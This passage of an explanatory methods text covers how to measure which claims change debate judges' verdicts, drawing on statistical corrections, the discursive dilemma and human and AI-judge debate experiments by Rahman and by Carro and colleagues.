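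For two groups and a yes-or-no vote, the average excess is about 1 / (2N × ln 2) bits, where N is the total number of judges and ln 2 is 0.693. With 40 judges, this is 0.018 bits. If about 60% of the judges accept V, their votes have 0.971 bits of uncertainty, so the colour of the buses would score 1.9% on average, which is more than C3's true score of 1.5%. With 380 judges, the excess falls to 0.2%.

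To correct for this, the experimenter estimates the score that chance alone would produce and subtracts it. The experimenter shuffles the labels that show which finding each judge received, recalculates the score, and repeats this a thousand times. The shuffled labels have no connection to the votes, so the average of these scores estimates the excess. Some corrected scores will be slightly negative and should be left that way, because rounding them up to zero would bring back part of the bias.

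### Judges who move in opposite directions

The difference between groups is an average, so it can be small even when a claim matters to every judge. Suppose a debater says that the city would pay for free buses by charging drivers more to park. All the judges start at 0.60. When they learn that the claim is true, the half who want fewer cars go up to 0.80, and the half who drive to work go down to 0.40. The average is still 0.60, so the mean shift is zero, even though the finding moved every judge by 0.20 and reversed half of the verdicts.

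If every judge thought the claim as likely true as false, the half who would move to 0.80 on hearing that it is true would move to 0.40 on hearing that it is false, and the other half would do the reverse. Both groups would then contain the same mixture of 0.80s and 0.40s, so comparing them would show no difference at all. Comparing either group with the one that heard nothing would reveal the problem, because everyone in that group would still be at 0.60.

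Asking for credences before and after the finding is even better, because it shows how far each judge moved. Some of that movement is noise, since someone asked the same question twice may say 0.60 and then 0.65. To correct for this, the experimenter can also ask the third group twice and subtract the average size of its changes. The experimenter can also ask beforehand whether each judge drives to work, and then compare drivers with drivers. Such divisions should be chosen before seeing the results, because dividing a panel in enough ways will eventually produce a difference by chance. Each subgroup also needs as many judges as an undivided panel would.

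The experiment on COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues contains a real case of opposite movements. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed some claims after a debate and others after talking to a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer in about half of the sessions. The table shows how often they were correct before and after:

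| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 63.4% to 56.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Debate | 64.2% to 71.1% | 62.0% to 69.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |

The adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, so the last column shows little change. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points.

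The individual sessions show even more movement. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it about 60% of the time and sceptics about 39%. When the answer was wrong, 78% of mainstream judges and 72% of sceptics gave it up. Mainstream judges were therefore more willing than sceptics to follow an adviser who contradicted them, whether or not the adviser was right.

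How sure the judges were beforehand also mattered in the debates. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% corrected it if their initial confidence was low (at most 40 out of 100), 50.0% if it was moderate, and 33.3% if it was strong (at least 70). Confidence made less difference among those who started with the right answer, where 11.8% gave it up if their confidence was low, 20.2% if it was moderate, and 13.1% if it was strong.

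These figures describe the effects of whole conversations, not of single claims, and the judges held their own views rather than randomly assigned ones. Each judge also took part in several sessions, so the 448 debate sessions provide less information than sessions with 448 different judges would. The researchers selected 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement with the adviser, so some of the difference between the two formats may come from differences between the judges. The researchers' statistical model gave weak evidence that prior views mattered more with an adviser than in a debate (p = 0.13).

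Prior beliefs can have a similar effect on AI judges. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about the topic. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. The average across the two groups changed by less than two points. An experimenter who measures a claim's average effect on judges should therefore also report how the effect varies with the judges' prior beliefs.

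### When the panel votes

If the judges must reach a joint verdict, the experimenter may care more about the result of the vote than about the average credence. Suppose nine judges divide 5–4 in favour of abolishing fares. A finding that moves one supporter from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the verdict, although the average credence falls by only about 0.01. Now suppose all nine are in favour. A finding that moves four of them from 0.80 to 0.40 lowers the average by about 0.18, but the panel still votes 5–4 for abolition.

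Whether a claim flips one particular panel is therefore partly luck. Estimating how often it would flip a panel of that size is more informative. If judges vote independently and each has an 80% chance of accepting V, a majority of nine will accept it 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, a majority will accept it 27% of the time. For C3, shares of 67% and 53% among individual judges become 86% and 57% for the panel, which increases the swing from 0.14 to 0.29.

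In Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges, one member's belief could greatly change how often the majority was right. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The panels came in pairs that differed only in the belief given to one judge, so that two judges had a correct general belief about the topic in one panel and only one did in the other. In one set of these panels, after the debate but before any discussion, the majority was right 93% of the time when two judges had the correct belief. The average for both kinds of panel was 49%, so the majority must have been right only about 5% of the time when one judge did.

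The verdict also depends on how the panel combines its judges' opinions. If five judges have a credence of 0.55 in V and four have 0.10, a majority accepts V, but the average credence is 0.35. The experimenter has to know which rule the panel will use before asking which claims would change the result.

Discussion makes the effect of a finding harder to trace, because judges influence one another. In Carro and colleagues' three-judge panels, 25.1% of the judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on an answer, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. A finding that persuades one judge might therefore change two votes, or none if that judge then gives way to the others. The experimenter should collect credences before the judges talk, and again afterwards if the effect of discussion is of interest.

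Judges who have talked to each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent judges. If judges talk in groups of m, and opinions within a group have a correlation of r, the number of judges needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With groups of seven and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.8, so a comparison that needed 20 independent judges per condition would need 56.

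### Confirming what most judges already believe

Confirming a claim can't move a single judge far if they already believe it, but it can reverse a panel's verdict even when most of the members already accept the claim.

The reason is a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate it with three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and a breach. One judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, another thinks there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third thinks there were both. Two of the three judges accept each condition, but only one thinks the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

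The same thing can happen with buses. Suppose three judges, Ana, Ben and Cara, agree that abolishing fares is right only if free buses would both cut traffic and relieve hardship:

| | Would free buses cut traffic? | Would they relieve hardship? | Should the city abolish fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

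The panel rejects abolition by 2–1. A referee then confirms that free buses would cut traffic. Ana and Cara believed this all along, but Ben did not. Because he already thinks free buses would relieve hardship, he now supports abolition, and the panel accepts it by 2–1. An experimenter who looked only at the majority's opinion on each claim would have dismissed the traffic claim as already agreed and missed the crux.

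If the referee had found that free buses would not cut traffic, all three judges would have rejected abolition and the verdict would have stayed the same. Suppose instead that the panel votes on the two claims and derives its verdict from them, which List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach. A majority believes each claim, so the panel would start by accepting abolition. The verdict would then flip if the referee refuted the traffic claim, but not if the referee confirmed it. The traffic claim is therefore a crux under either procedure, but which finding flips the verdict depends on how the panel votes.

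Another of List and Pettit's examples shows that testing one claim at a time can miss claims that change the verdict only in combination. Three workers have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim has a 2–1 majority but all three workers vote against the device. Confirming only that the danger is serious, or only that the device is effective, would persuade just the worker who had doubted that claim, and the vote would be 2–1 against. Confirming both would persuade two workers, and the vote would be 2–1 in favor.

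List and Pettit prove that any procedure resembling majority voting in certain basic ways can produce such conflicts, in which the group's judgments contradict one another even when every member is consistent. An experimenter therefore can't avoid them with a cleverer way to count votes on each claim. It is safer to record each judge's opinion on every claim along with their verdict, work out whose verdict each finding would change, and only then add up the votes.

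### Checking the test without an answer key

An experimenter can check the procedure on artificial judges whose cruxes are known, since nobody can look up the true cruxes of a real debate on bus fares. The simplest way is to simulate the judges in code. The experimenter might program a thousand judges with varied starting credences and an average swing of 0.40 on C1, 0.14 on C3, and zero on an irrelevant claim about the colour of the buses. They then run the whole procedure many times, from random assignment to the correction for testing several claims. If the groups are large enough for 80% power, C1 should pass in about 80% of the runs. The irrelevant claim should pass in about 5%, or less after the correction. The experimenter can also add judges for whom either of two claims is enough, to see whether the test misses both.

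Simulations like these check the statistics but not whether real judges understand the finding or believe it. Language models with assigned beliefs are a slightly better test of this because they have to read the transcript, but they don't always follow the assignment. Carro and colleagues tried several ways of giving beliefs to smaller, openly available models. The most effective method combined instructions, an invented personal background, and direct changes to the model's internal activity, but the models' answers still matched the intended belief only 79% of the time on average. If the test fails to recover an assigned crux, the experimenter should first check that the model adopted it.

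With real people, a basic check is to repeat the test on a new panel and see whether the same claims rank highest. Another is to split a single panel randomly in half and correlate the swings from the two halves. If that correlation is 0.50, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between two full panels as 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50), or 0.67. A low correlation may mean that the panel is too small or that the claims matter about equally. A high one shows that the results are repeatable, but not that they measure what they should, because a badly worded finding could mislead every panel in the same way.

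The third group, which hears no finding, makes it easy to compare stated shifts with observed ones. After these judges have voted, the experimenter asks them the four "what if" questions. Because judges are assigned to groups at random, this group's average stated swing should match the difference between the other two groups if people predict their own responses well. If the stated swing is 0.30 and the observed swing is 0.40, the judges have understated how much they depend on the claim, or some of them have answered a different question, perhaps by holding the bus service fixed.

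The most demanding check is to predict the verdicts of judges who had no part in measuring the swing. Suppose that in the first panel, 80% of judges accepted abolition when told C1 was true and 40% when told it was false. The experimenter predicts that new judges will accept abolition if told C1 is true and reject it if told C1 is false. If the shares hold and the two groups are equal in size, these predictions will be right 70% of the time. Predicting that everyone will accept abolition would be right only 60% of the time. For C3, the experimenter would predict acceptance after either finding, which is the same as predicting that everyone will accept. To detect any improvement, the experimenter would have to predict credences or score the predicted probabilities.

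Such predictions should be compared with a simple rule. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same debates as their human participants, and its verdict matched the person's in 67.9% of sessions, or 66.1% when it also received the person's background and beliefs about COVID-19. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but below the 70.1% that would have come from always predicting the correct answer, since people were correct that often. The personal details were more useful with a single adviser, where they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%, compared with 60.0% for the same rule.

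Even when nobody knows the correct answer to a question, the experimenter can predict as a baseline that new judges will decide as most earlier judges did. A measured swing deserves more trust if it predicts new judges' responses to the finding more accurately than this baseline does.
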